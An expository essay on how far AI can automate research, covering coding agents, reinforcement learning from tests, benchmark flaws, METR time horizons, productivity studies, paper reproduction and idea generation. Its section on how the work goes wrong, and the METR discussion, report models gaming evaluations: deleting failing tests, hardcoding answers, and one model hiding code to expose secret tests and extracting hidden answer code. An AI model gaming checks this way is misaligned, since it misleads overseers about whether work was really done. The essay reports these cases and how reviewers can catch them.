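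The first fix was wrong, and the agent recovered because a test exposed the mistake. Catching mistakes matters more as tasks get longer. If a task takes 20 steps and each goes right 95 percent of the time, an agent that never notices its mistakes finishes correctly 36 percent of the time (0.95^20). If it notices and repairs four out of five mistakes, each step effectively goes right 99 percent of the time, and the agent finishes correctly 82 percent of the time.

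The command line suits a language model because both the actions and the results are text. Programmers built it for people who type, decades before language models could use it, and the web is full of commands with their output and error messages with explanations. On a graphical screen, the model would have to interpret an image and choose where to click, and a robot would have to move something. A command also usually finishes in seconds, and the agent can work on a disposable copy of the code. The command line works less well when the result isn't text, as when a web page passes its tests but looks wrong.

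### Learning from tests

Pretraining gives a model many examples of finished code and rather fewer of the dead ends on the way to it. Developers can add practice through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Details vary between laboratories, but one common version works as follows:

1. Developers take a project in which somebody has already fixed a bug, restore the code from before the fix, and keep the tests that the fix made pass.
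2. The model attempts the task several times, say eight, in separate copies of the project. The attempts differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random.
3. A program runs the tests and gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward, r̄, from each attempt's reward. If two of the eight pass, r̄ is 0.25, so the passing attempts get +0.75 and the others −0.25.
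5. It then changes the model's parameters to make the tokens of the better attempts more probable and those of the worse attempts less probable.

In symbols, the change in the parameters is proportional to

Σ (rᵢ − r̄) × ∇ log p(attemptᵢ)

where ∇ log p(attemptᵢ) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make attempt i more probable.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight pass, every rᵢ − r̄ is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a success rate of p per attempt, the chance that a group includes both passes and failures is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. This is over 99 percent when p is one half, 15 percent when p is one in fifty, and less than one in 100,000 when p is one in a million. Developers therefore need tasks near the edge of the starting model's ability, as well as a starting model that sometimes succeeds. On Codex's half-percent cipher problem, about one group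 in 25 would have contained a success.

The method is also crude, because an attempt may contain two hundred commands, some of them pointless, and they all share one reward. As tasks get longer, each reward requires more compute, and it becomes harder to tell from the reward which steps were good.

### Why coding came first

The abundance of code and annotated examples explains early progress in automated coding well, but later progress less well. There is also plenty of writing about law and history, yet good agents for those fields did not appear at the same time.

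Automated checks fill part of that gap. AI has improved at mathematics as well as coding, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying reporting by MIT Technology Review, says reinforcement learning drove both gains because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction.

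The remaining explanation is that laboratories chose coding. Paleka (2025), in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, argues that every serious laboratory is trying to automate AI research and development, and prioritizes other abilities only to raise or earn money. He argues that coding agents were basically the only competent agents of 2025 because the industry is small and can't pursue many goals at once. By his account, developers first built systems for specific tasks, then from 2019 to 2023 abilities improved across the board as a side effect of training on the internet, and since then developers have again chosen what to improve.

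Priorities must have affected the pace, but I. J. Good's machine designer would have been a priority in any decade, and wanting it was not enough to produce it. Paleka himself lists reasons to target the engineering parts of research. They take up much of a researcher's time, developers can generate many examples with clear rewards, and people do the work at a keyboard, so a laboratory can record its own staff and train a model to imitate them. Most of these reasons concern whether training would work. Laboratories seem to have chosen coding partly because text and tests had already made it feasible.

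The explanations lead to different predictions for other occupations. Paleka expects automation to reach teachers and novelists rather abruptly, once laboratories have finished automating AI research and turn to those jobs. If AI improved at coding mainly because code is easy to check, laboratories will make less progress there, because novels have no equivalent of a test suite.

None of the explanations fully accounts for one set of figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). Both kinds of work matter to the laboratory, and engineers can test and time serving code. The serving tasks may have been longer or harder. Still, a test only helps an agent that can get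 near a solution, and a large private system contains much that isn't in any public repository.

### SWE-bench and its flawed tests

Researchers can judge an agent's code by running tests the agent hasn't seen, by asking whether the project's maintainers would accept it, or by watching what happens once people use it. Running tests is by far the easiest, and the best-known benchmark, SWE-bench, relied on it. The benchmark gives a model a real open-source project and a real bug report, much as in the session above. The model's change must pass the tests that came with the human fix, without breaking tests that passed before.

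When SWE-bench appeared in late 2023, the best model solved about 2 percent of the problems. Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from Anthropic, reached 93.9 percent, according to *Automating AI Research* by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026). Clark considers the benchmark a reliable proxy for coding ability and attributes the remaining few percent to the kind of noise that every benchmark has.

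In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500-problem version that developers usually report, and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding. The Decoder described the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions. For example, a test might require a function name that appears in the original fix but not in the bug report. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

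These findings make the top scores hard to interpret. At least 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, but a model that scores 93.9 percent fails only about 30, so it must have passed around 50 problems whose tests reject some correct answers. It may have guessed the form the tests require, since programmers follow conventions, or learned the answers in training. The rise from 2 percent is far too large for these faults to explain, but a difference of a few points between two recent models means little.

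### Time horizons

A percentage also doesn't reveal how large a job a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, addressed this by introducing the 50 percent time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, or estimates the time where it has no usable measurement. Agents then attempt the same tasks several times each. For each model, METR (2026) fits a logistic curve that relates success to the length of the task:

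p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

- p is the predicted chance of success.
- t is the time that the task takes a person.
- h is the model's 50 percent horizon, because p is one half when t equals h.
- β is the slope, meaning how fast success falls off as tasks get longer.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) at 50 percent success on METR's older set of tasks, and only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two points determine the whole curve. The ratio 289/27 is 10.7, and log₂ 10.7 is 3.4, so the points are 3.4 doublings apart. At 50 percent the odds of success are 1 to 1 and their logarithm is 0. At 80 percent they are 4 to 1, with a natural logarithm of 1.39. The slope is therefore 1.39/3.4, or about 0.4 in log-odds for each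 doubling of task length. (In the formula above, with natural logarithms, β is 0.58.)

| Task length for a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |

The curve is shallow, so it predicts that the model has a one-in-three chance of completing a two-day job but also a one-in-five chance of failing a task that takes a person less than half an hour. With a slope of 1 and the same 50 percent horizon, the 80 percent horizon would have been 110 minutes. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised will usually care more about the 80 percent figure.

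METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon describes how long a task takes a person, and that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. People often misread it as how long an agent can work. Anthropic, for instance, has written that Mythos Preview "could work for" at least 16 hours. The 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new hire does in two hours than to what an experienced colleague does.

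In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, which raised its estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon to 320 minutes. On the new set, METR (2026) found that the horizons of leading models had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with 109 days on the old set, so some of the apparent acceleration came from changing the tasks. Both doubling times are much shorter than the average of seven months since 2019.

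The estimates then began to exceed what METR's tasks could reliably measure. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that in early April the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. It quotes METR's David Rein as warning that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In May, METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

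Only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, none takes over 30 hours, and METR has measured human times for just five of the 31. A few tasks can therefore change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's result dropped from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mostly because it had done very well on a handful of public research-engineering tasks.

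Models occasionally fail at very easy tasks, which flattens the fitted curve and pushes the 50 percent point outwards. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, this improvement lowered the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to 9. Until March 2026, a mistake in the fitting method also made all the slopes too shallow, which inflated recent horizons by up to 20 percent and would have affected the Opus 4.5 figures above.

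Cheating was the main difficulty in measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In June, METR (2026) estimated 11.3 hours if it counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considers none of these estimates robust. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, for which METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker on tasks that call for judgement than on coding.

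Horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that would take four to eight. A model with a horizon of 12 hours or more on METR's tasks should do considerably better. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues from such data that forecasts based on benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He has a good case about the current level of ability, but the growth is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's two figures were only 23 and 13 percent in March. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research institute Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

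### What happens when people use it

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known test of whether AI makes programmers faster. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) reports that tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed, even though the developers thought it was speeding them up. The trial covered tools from the first half of 2025, so it is now mainly of historical interest, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to be careful with self-reported gains.

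Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the original group. For those ten, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. For the newcomers, the estimate was 4 percent less. METR (2026) calls these results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers said they were holding back some tasks to avoid doing them by hand. One said he avoided submitting issues that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates but can't say by how much.

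Giving everyone the same task avoids this problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, reports a pilot in which participants had eight hours of their own working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from using a better model, and the gain over working without AI must be measured separately.

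Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality, and that the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

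Claude's real share is probably higher than 80 percent. If Claude wrote only 80 percent of eight times the old output, the remaining fifth would be 1.6 times as much as engineers merged in 2024, and they are unlikely to have typed more by hand than before. Anthropic says that the remainder includes automatically generated code and that its records miss some of Claude's work. People still set the goals, however, which the share of lines does not measure.

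Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76 percent of coding sessions on the most open-ended problems, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible, and confirmed a fix in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. The problem was much larger than the shop's bug, but Claude could again test each guess quickly. There is more reason for caution about the 76 percent figure, because another Claude model judged which sessions succeeded and the mix of tasks changes from month to month.

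Outside the laboratories, finished software has grown much less than code. Anthropic notes that GitHub recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent, with no corresponding rise in downloads. Some of the extra code may be groundwork for later releases. Writing code was also probably only one of the things holding releases back.

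### How the work goes wrong

Training that rewards a model for passing tests also rewards it for passing them by cheating. In the shop example, the model could have deleted the chart test that failed, or made the function return the right value only for the customer named in the test. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in more elaborate ways. On one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed information about the secret tests, and on another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. If cheating like this succeeds during training, the model learns to do it more often.

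Reviewers can look for test edits that the bug report didn't call for, and for values in the code that match the test data suspiciously well. New tests written by someone who hasn't seen the solution catch more, but writing them makes the check more work.

Even code written in good faith needs review. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reviewing colleagues' changes would need eight hours to review eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck, and it now has Claude check every proposed change first. When Anthropic ran this check on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. The check is useful, but people would still have to find the other two-thirds. On an overloaded team, unreviewed changes may pile up, or people may keep up only by approving long changes within a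 minute.

Code that works today can also make later changes harder. When METR ran an agent on a few tasks from its 2025 trial, the code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review, according to the METR progress report. Reviewers care about things that tests don't measure, such as documentation and whether a change duplicates code elsewhere in the project. Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though they did not all agree. Such opinions are hard to verify quickly, because poor structure shows up mainly when someone has to change the code again and a small fix takes a day.

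## Reading the literature, and what papers leave out

Reading is the part of research that AI is most likely to be able to do through language skill alone, if it can do any part that way. The researcher with the new normalisation step has to find earlier papers on the idea and work out what their authors did. If she wants to build on a result, she should reproduce it first. She also has to notice what the papers leave out, which is harder because nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

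*NatureBench* (2026) lists search systems such as PaperQA2 and OpenScholar, which retrieve papers and write answers or literature reviews with citations. A grader can open a cited paper and check whether it supports the claim. Relevant papers that a system misses are harder to count. Suppose experts list 40 relevant papers and a system returns 50, including 30 of theirs. Its recall is 75 percent (30 of 40) and its precision is 60 percent (30 of 50). But the experts may have missed some papers too, so a few of the other 20 could be relevant. A literature search also won't return failed experiments that nobody wrote up.

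Extracting details is easier to grade because the answers are short. LAB-Bench, for example, covers the figures, tables and protocols in biology papers. Judging whether a paper's findings hold up is much harder to test. REPRO-BENCH gives an agent a social science paper and asks it to rate, from 1 to 4, how well the main findings reproduce. According to *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents still perform poorly at this. Reproduction has the most developed tests, probably because a rerun experiment gives graders a number to compare.

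### Rerunning a paper from its own code

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an agent could rerun a study when given its original code and data. Siegel and colleagues took 90 papers from computer science, medicine and social science and wrote questions about the code's output, such as a neural network's test accuracy at a given point in training. At the hardest level, the agent received the code, the data and a short file of instructions. It had to install the required software libraries, work out which command to run, and find the answer in the output. Siegel and colleagues ran each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range predicted from those runs. To pass a task, an agent had to answer every question about the paper correctly.

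Rerunning a paper's code is tedious for people, since authors often forget to record library versions and old libraries may not run on new machines. In 2024 the best agent solved 21 percent of the hardest tasks. It solved only 60 percent of the easiest ones, where it just had to find the answers in the output of a successful run.

Kapoor declared the benchmark solved fifteen months later, in December 2025, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding scaffold. The leaderboard's *Claude Code* page lists a score of 77.78 percent for Opus 4.5 with this scaffold, before Kapoor's team corrected some grading errors by hand. Part of the improvement since 2024 came from the scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 28.9 percent with the benchmark's original scaffold. With Claude Code, it scored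 46.67 percent.

Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, then examined the agents' logs. Among the 45 hardest tasks, they found 15 errors and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as copying an answer from a file left over from an earlier run. But these flaws don't explain the high scores. On a corrected set of 39 tasks, the best agent scored 100 percent and four others scored 97.4 percent. Two agents also scored 100 percent on a separate set of 19 tasks, nearly all from fields the original benchmark did not cover, such as physics and engineering.

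Some of the remaining failures were reading errors. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 calculated all four scores for a drug-sensitivity benchmark and then reported the wrong one. In another, it couldn't find the data, looked up the paper's results on the web, and submitted a figure from a different experimental condition. The agents also judged their own work poorly. Across repeated runs of five agents, they passed 93 percent of the time but gave an average confidence of 32 percent. Their confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, so a researcher can't use it to decide which results to check.

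Nadgir and colleagues also measured how much an agent helps a person. Five of the researchers tried to reproduce results from 20 machine learning and social science papers, sometimes alone and sometimes with GPT-5.4, with a three-hour limit. Sessions without the agent took 2.11 times as long. The true difference is probably larger, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent hit the time limit and none of those with it did. The agent did everything after setup by itself in 19 of its 25 sessions. The study had few participants, and the papers had no independently verified answers, so this is good evidence about speed but not about correctness.

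CORE-Bench provides little evidence of what papers leave out, because Siegel and colleagues chose studies that they could reproduce, with code that ran in under 45 minutes. Ordinary papers are harder to reproduce. Independent researchers completely reproduced only 18 of the 28 papers with code and data in the 2022 round of a machine-learning reproducibility challenge. In six cases, they failed even after talking to the original authors.

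### Rebuilding a paper without its code

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an agent can replicate a paper without its original code. The agent gets one of 20 papers from a leading machine-learning conference, writes all the code for the experiments, and submits a script that produces the results. The evaluators run the script on a fresh machine, and a language model grades the outcome. For each paper, one of the original authors helped write a rubric that divides the replication into small requirements, with 8,316 across the 20 papers. Each requirement concerns whether the code looks right, whether it ran, or whether the results match the paper.

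The requirements form a tree. Each one at the bottom scores 1 or 0, and each branch gets the weighted average of the items below it:

S = Σ wᵢSᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose a paper's main method has a weight of 3 and its comparison with older methods has a weight of 1. If an agent earns 40 percent for the method and nothing for the comparison, its total score is (3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0) / 4, or 30 percent. It may have earned all of that for code, without reproducing any results.

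In the main experiment, the best agent used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and scored 21.0 percent. Starace and colleagues also recruited people who had or were working towards doctorates in machine learning. On three of the papers, the best of three human attempts scored 41.4 percent after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6 percent for OpenAI's o1. The model led in the first hours but then stopped improving, and the people overtook it after a day. When graders looked only at the code, o1's average over all 20 papers rose from 24.4 to 43.4 percent, so it was considerably better at writing code that looked right than at getting results from it.

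The agents also had help that a reader doesn't normally get. Each paper came with an addendum in which its authors clarified points and noted what was out of scope, much as they might in a full reply to a researcher who wrote to them.

These scores are well out of date. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), an overview of automated research, warns that an older model's score is weak evidence of how a newer one would do. Newer tests cover other fields and use different rubrics, so their results aren't directly comparable with PaperBench scores, but they show where agents have trouble. *PRBench* (March 2026) tested agents on 30 tasks from physics papers. Several understood the methods moderately well, but none reproduced a paper from end to end, and the best overall score was 34 percent.

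UniPat AI's *PaperBenchX* (October 2026) covers 93 tasks in areas such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, most of which require specialised simulation software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earned 59 percent of the available credit on average, but it passed the 90 percent mark for full reproduction on only 13 tasks. On 71 tasks, no agent passed it. The agents often made good progress building and running a simulation but then failed to show that the results supported the original paper's claim, which matters because a simulation can run without errors and give plausible numbers for the wrong physical system.

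Agents reached the ceiling when they had the code but fell well short of it when they had to reconstruct an experiment from a description. Information missing from the description may be partly responsible, and the sociology of science offers some support for this. The gap alone doesn't prove it, because reconstructing an experiment also involves far more programming and more chances to go wrong.

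### The laser that nobody built from a paper

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied how a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser, spread between laboratories. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced it in 1970. It was neither large nor expensive, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could build another in a few days. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone from one. His 1985 book *Changing Order*, as quoted on *Collins*, a web page about his work, adds that nobody succeeded when their informant was a "middle man".

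The papers fell short for several reasons. Some authors held details back because laboratories competed for grants and credit. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Other details were missing because nobody knew they mattered. One laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, which builders at the time thought insignificant, and a visitor recognised this only from previous experience. The written advice could also be wrong. A source laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely, which one laboratory found impossible. But another laboratory filed them roughly to shape, and an American group used lengths of aluminium banister rail, both with complete success.

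Collins also argued that all knowledge rests partly on tacit rules that may be impossible to write down, including the rules for using the letter x in algebra. His evidence from the laser supports a narrower claim. He conceded that somebody might build a laser from papers or even reinvent it, and that authors wrote the early articles mainly to claim priority. One later article gave scale drawings and part numbers, but the American laboratory that set out to follow it began by telephoning the authors. In a later study of measurements on sapphire, Collins (2001) also attributed at least part of a long delay to tacit knowledge of how to make the measurements.

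### Talking like an expert

Collins's later work bears more directly on language models. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), he and Robert Evans distinguished two abilities that scientists usually have together: contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, and interactional expertise, the ability to talk about the field as its members do. A person can gain interactional expertise through long conversation with those members, without ever doing an experiment.

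Collins had tested this on himself. He was a sociologist who had spent many years among gravitational-wave physicists, and in 2006 he and one of the physicists each answered seven technical questions in writing. Nine researchers in the field read both sets of answers and tried to pick out the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and two chose Collins. He could not build or run a gravitational-wave detector, and didn't claim he could. Someone who judges a system by how it talks about research could therefore badly overestimate what it can do.

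The test also supports the language view to some extent, because it shows how much an outsider can learn through talk alone. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins says that science is more a matter of "learning a language or culture" than of passing on separate facts. But he thinks people learn a field's language by spending time with its members, and that reading isn't enough. Taber (2013), reviewing one of his books, explains that Collins places an important kind of tacit knowledge in society rather than in individuals, and thinks machines can't perform actions that depend on interpreting a social context.

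He has since extended the argument to language models, in an article on why artificial intelligence needs the sociology of knowledge. He accepts that they handle language startlingly well but denies that learning from the internet amounts to growing up among people. He connects this difference with their tendency to produce made-up claims as fluently as facts. He allows that future systems might acquire some equivalent of growing up among people.

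A pretrained model that only answers questions is like Collins among the physicists, able to discuss experiments but not run them. An agent can run an experiment and see what happens, and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives it a lot of practice. On short programming tasks, this has clearly produced contributory expertise. The distinction between discussing work and contributing to it still matters where practice is scarce. The PRBench agents understood methods fairly well but got the numbers wrong, which is roughly what we would expect from that distinction.

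### What a laboratory's records contain

The objection is weaker for AI research than for laser building, because a program is already text, and copying the file copies everything in it, whether or not anyone knows which lines matter. A drawing of a laser omits most of the laser's physical properties, including the ones nobody has thought about. Siegel and colleagues open with an old remark that an article about computational science is "merely advertising of the scholarship", and that the scholarship itself is the software and the instructions that produced the figures. The CORE-Bench results support this, since agents with the software could usually reproduce the figures.

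A laboratory also keeps configuration files, logs of past runs and years of chat messages, all of which a model can read. How much these records would help depends on why the papers left details out.

| Why papers leave it out | Case from the laser laboratories | A possible case in AI research | Would internal records show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors held it back | Visitors saw only part of the apparatus | A company keeps its mixture of training data secret | Yes, in the configuration files |
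| Nobody knew it mattered | Inductance of a transformer | A default setting in a software library | Usually, but among thousands of other settings |
| The accepted advice is wrong | Precise machining of electrodes | A precaution that everyone copies and nobody needs | Only if somebody once ran the experiment without it |
| Nobody put the skill into words | Help that came through visits and new staff | A sense, from the first hours of a run, that it will fail | In part: the log shows that someone stopped the run, but often not why |

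The first two rows are mostly problems of access, which a model could overcome if it had permission to read the files. The last row is closest to what Collins meant by tacit knowledge. When a senior researcher glances at a graph and says that the run looks wrong, there is no record of it unless the conversation is in writing. But a model might learn the same judgement without anyone explaining it, by comparing a thousand logs of runs that people stopped early with a thousand logs of runs that they allowed to finish.

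### Predicting experiments from past records

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested something close to this. A research world model, in their sense, predicts the result of an experiment before anyone runs it. They collected 2,653 records of real experiments from nine research environments, which together had used about 172,000 hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. An environment is a starting model with its data, code, budget and measure of success. Six concerned pretraining and the others later training or faster running of finished models. The procedure was simple:

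1. The researchers describe an environment to a language model, along with a proposed change, such as a different learning-rate schedule.
2. In some conditions they also put records of earlier experiments into the prompt, each with the change that someone made and the gain that resulted.
3. The model predicts the gain from the new change.
4. The researchers compare the predicted ranking of many such changes with the ranking that real experiments gave.

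They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. For n changes without ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of change i. If a model ranks four changes correctly except for swapping the best two, the squared differences sum to 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/60, or 0.8.

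Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.51 across five environments with no records and 0.77 with records from the same environment. Records from other environments also helped, but less. On five pretraining environments, the average rose from 0.63 to 0.73 when the model had records only from the other four.

Wang and colleagues compared 13 language models in one environment, which trains a model of 100 million parameters. Their correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the worst model with records beat the best one without. Without records, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from low to maximum increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, whereas adding records at low effort increased it to 0.89. The finding that records matter more than the choice of model comes from this environment alone and might not hold in others.

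Nearest-neighbour regression, a simple statistical method, predicts the result of a new experiment from the results of the most similar past ones. In the same environment, it scored 0.78 with the records, well above any language model without them. Opus 5 with the records scored 0.90. Most of the performance in that environment therefore came from the records, and the language model improved on it.

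When the records came from other environments, the order reversed. Nearest-neighbour regression averaged 0.36, far below the 0.63 that Opus 5 reached with no records. In one case the proposed change was a variant of Muon, an optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere, so the regression predicted a gain of 0.018. But this environment already used Muon, and the change made results worse by 0.036. Opus 5, without any records, had predicted a drop of 0.035. Skill with language seems to matter most when someone has to judge whether an old result applies to a new situation, which is a large part of why researchers read the literature.

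Better predictions also led to better choices of experiment. Each method could choose 24 experiments in total over eight rounds. Records from the same environment raised the best gain found by 15.8 percent, and records from other environments raised it by 11.6 percent. However, the records from other environments did not improve selection in one of the five pretraining environments, and in the work on running models faster, the regression chose slightly better experiments than Opus 5 did with the same records.

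This gives some support to Aschenbrenner's expectation that AI could acquire research taste from a laboratory's past experiments, and makes access to those experiments valuable. Two companies can use the same language model and read the same papers, but each can show the model only its own failed experiments. Wang and colleagues warn that the method could concentrate advantages among organisations with large archives. They also recommend preserving experiments that brought no improvement, which are the least likely to appear in a paper.

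The advantage may be modest at small scale. The average record took about 65 chip-hours to produce, so the 244 records behind the eight-round result would take roughly 16,000, or about two weeks on 48 chips. A university group could perhaps produce that many, but it couldn't produce records of training at the scale of a frontier model. The pretraining experiments here all used models with fewer than 200 million parameters, so they don't show how well small-scale records predict results at a much larger scale. Real archives are also messier than this one, which the researchers built themselves, with every change and result in a standard form. An engineer who tries five settings may record only the one that worked.

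## Choosing questions and experiments

After reading the earlier work, the researcher with the new normalisation step has to decide whether her idea deserves any compute. Suppose forty people at her laboratory each propose five experiments a month and the cluster can run only sixty. Somebody has to reject seven in ten proposals before seeing any results.

Choosing questions and experiments requires research taste, which combines several skills that researchers can test separately: proposing ideas, ranking them, designing the next experiment after seeing the first result, and deciding when to stop because the result is solid or the idea has failed. Predicting results helps with all of these, and records of past experiments make prediction much easier.

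A research proposal is a page or two of English, so writing one seems well suited to a language model, but readers can't tell from the proposal whether the method works. That depends on the models and data. Because the proposal describes something nobody has done yet, readers can judge only whether the idea sounds new and the plan is coherent. Language models have processed a great many papers and can imitate both qualities.

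### Ideas that read well

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first large comparison of ideas from experts and from a language model. They paid 49 researchers in natural language processing (NLP) $300 each to write one idea within ten days, with a $1,000 bonus for the best five. All the ideas were for better ways to prompt language models and needed little compute to test. The competing agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved related papers, generated 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics, discarded near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament of paired comparisons. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the model's ideas from the human ones did no better than chance, guessing right half the time.

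In 298 blind reviews, 79 experts rated the model's ideas as significantly more novel than ideas written by experts, but slightly less feasible. The model's output as a whole looked less original, since only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas it generated per topic were left after duplicates were removed.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, then had people carry the ideas out. They randomly assigned 24 of the model's ideas and 19 of the experts' to 43 researchers, who didn't know where their idea came from. Each had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of dataset but not the proposed method. Another 58 experts reviewed the finished projects blind. The scores are out of 10:

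| | Experts' ideas, before | Experts' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores on all four, but with only 43 projects that difference isn't significant. Counting each of the 181 reviews as a separate data point makes it significant for everything except novelty, but this is too generous because the four or five reviews of one project are not independent. The evidence for the larger drop is therefore strong, while the evidence that the experts' ideas overtook the model's is only suggestive.

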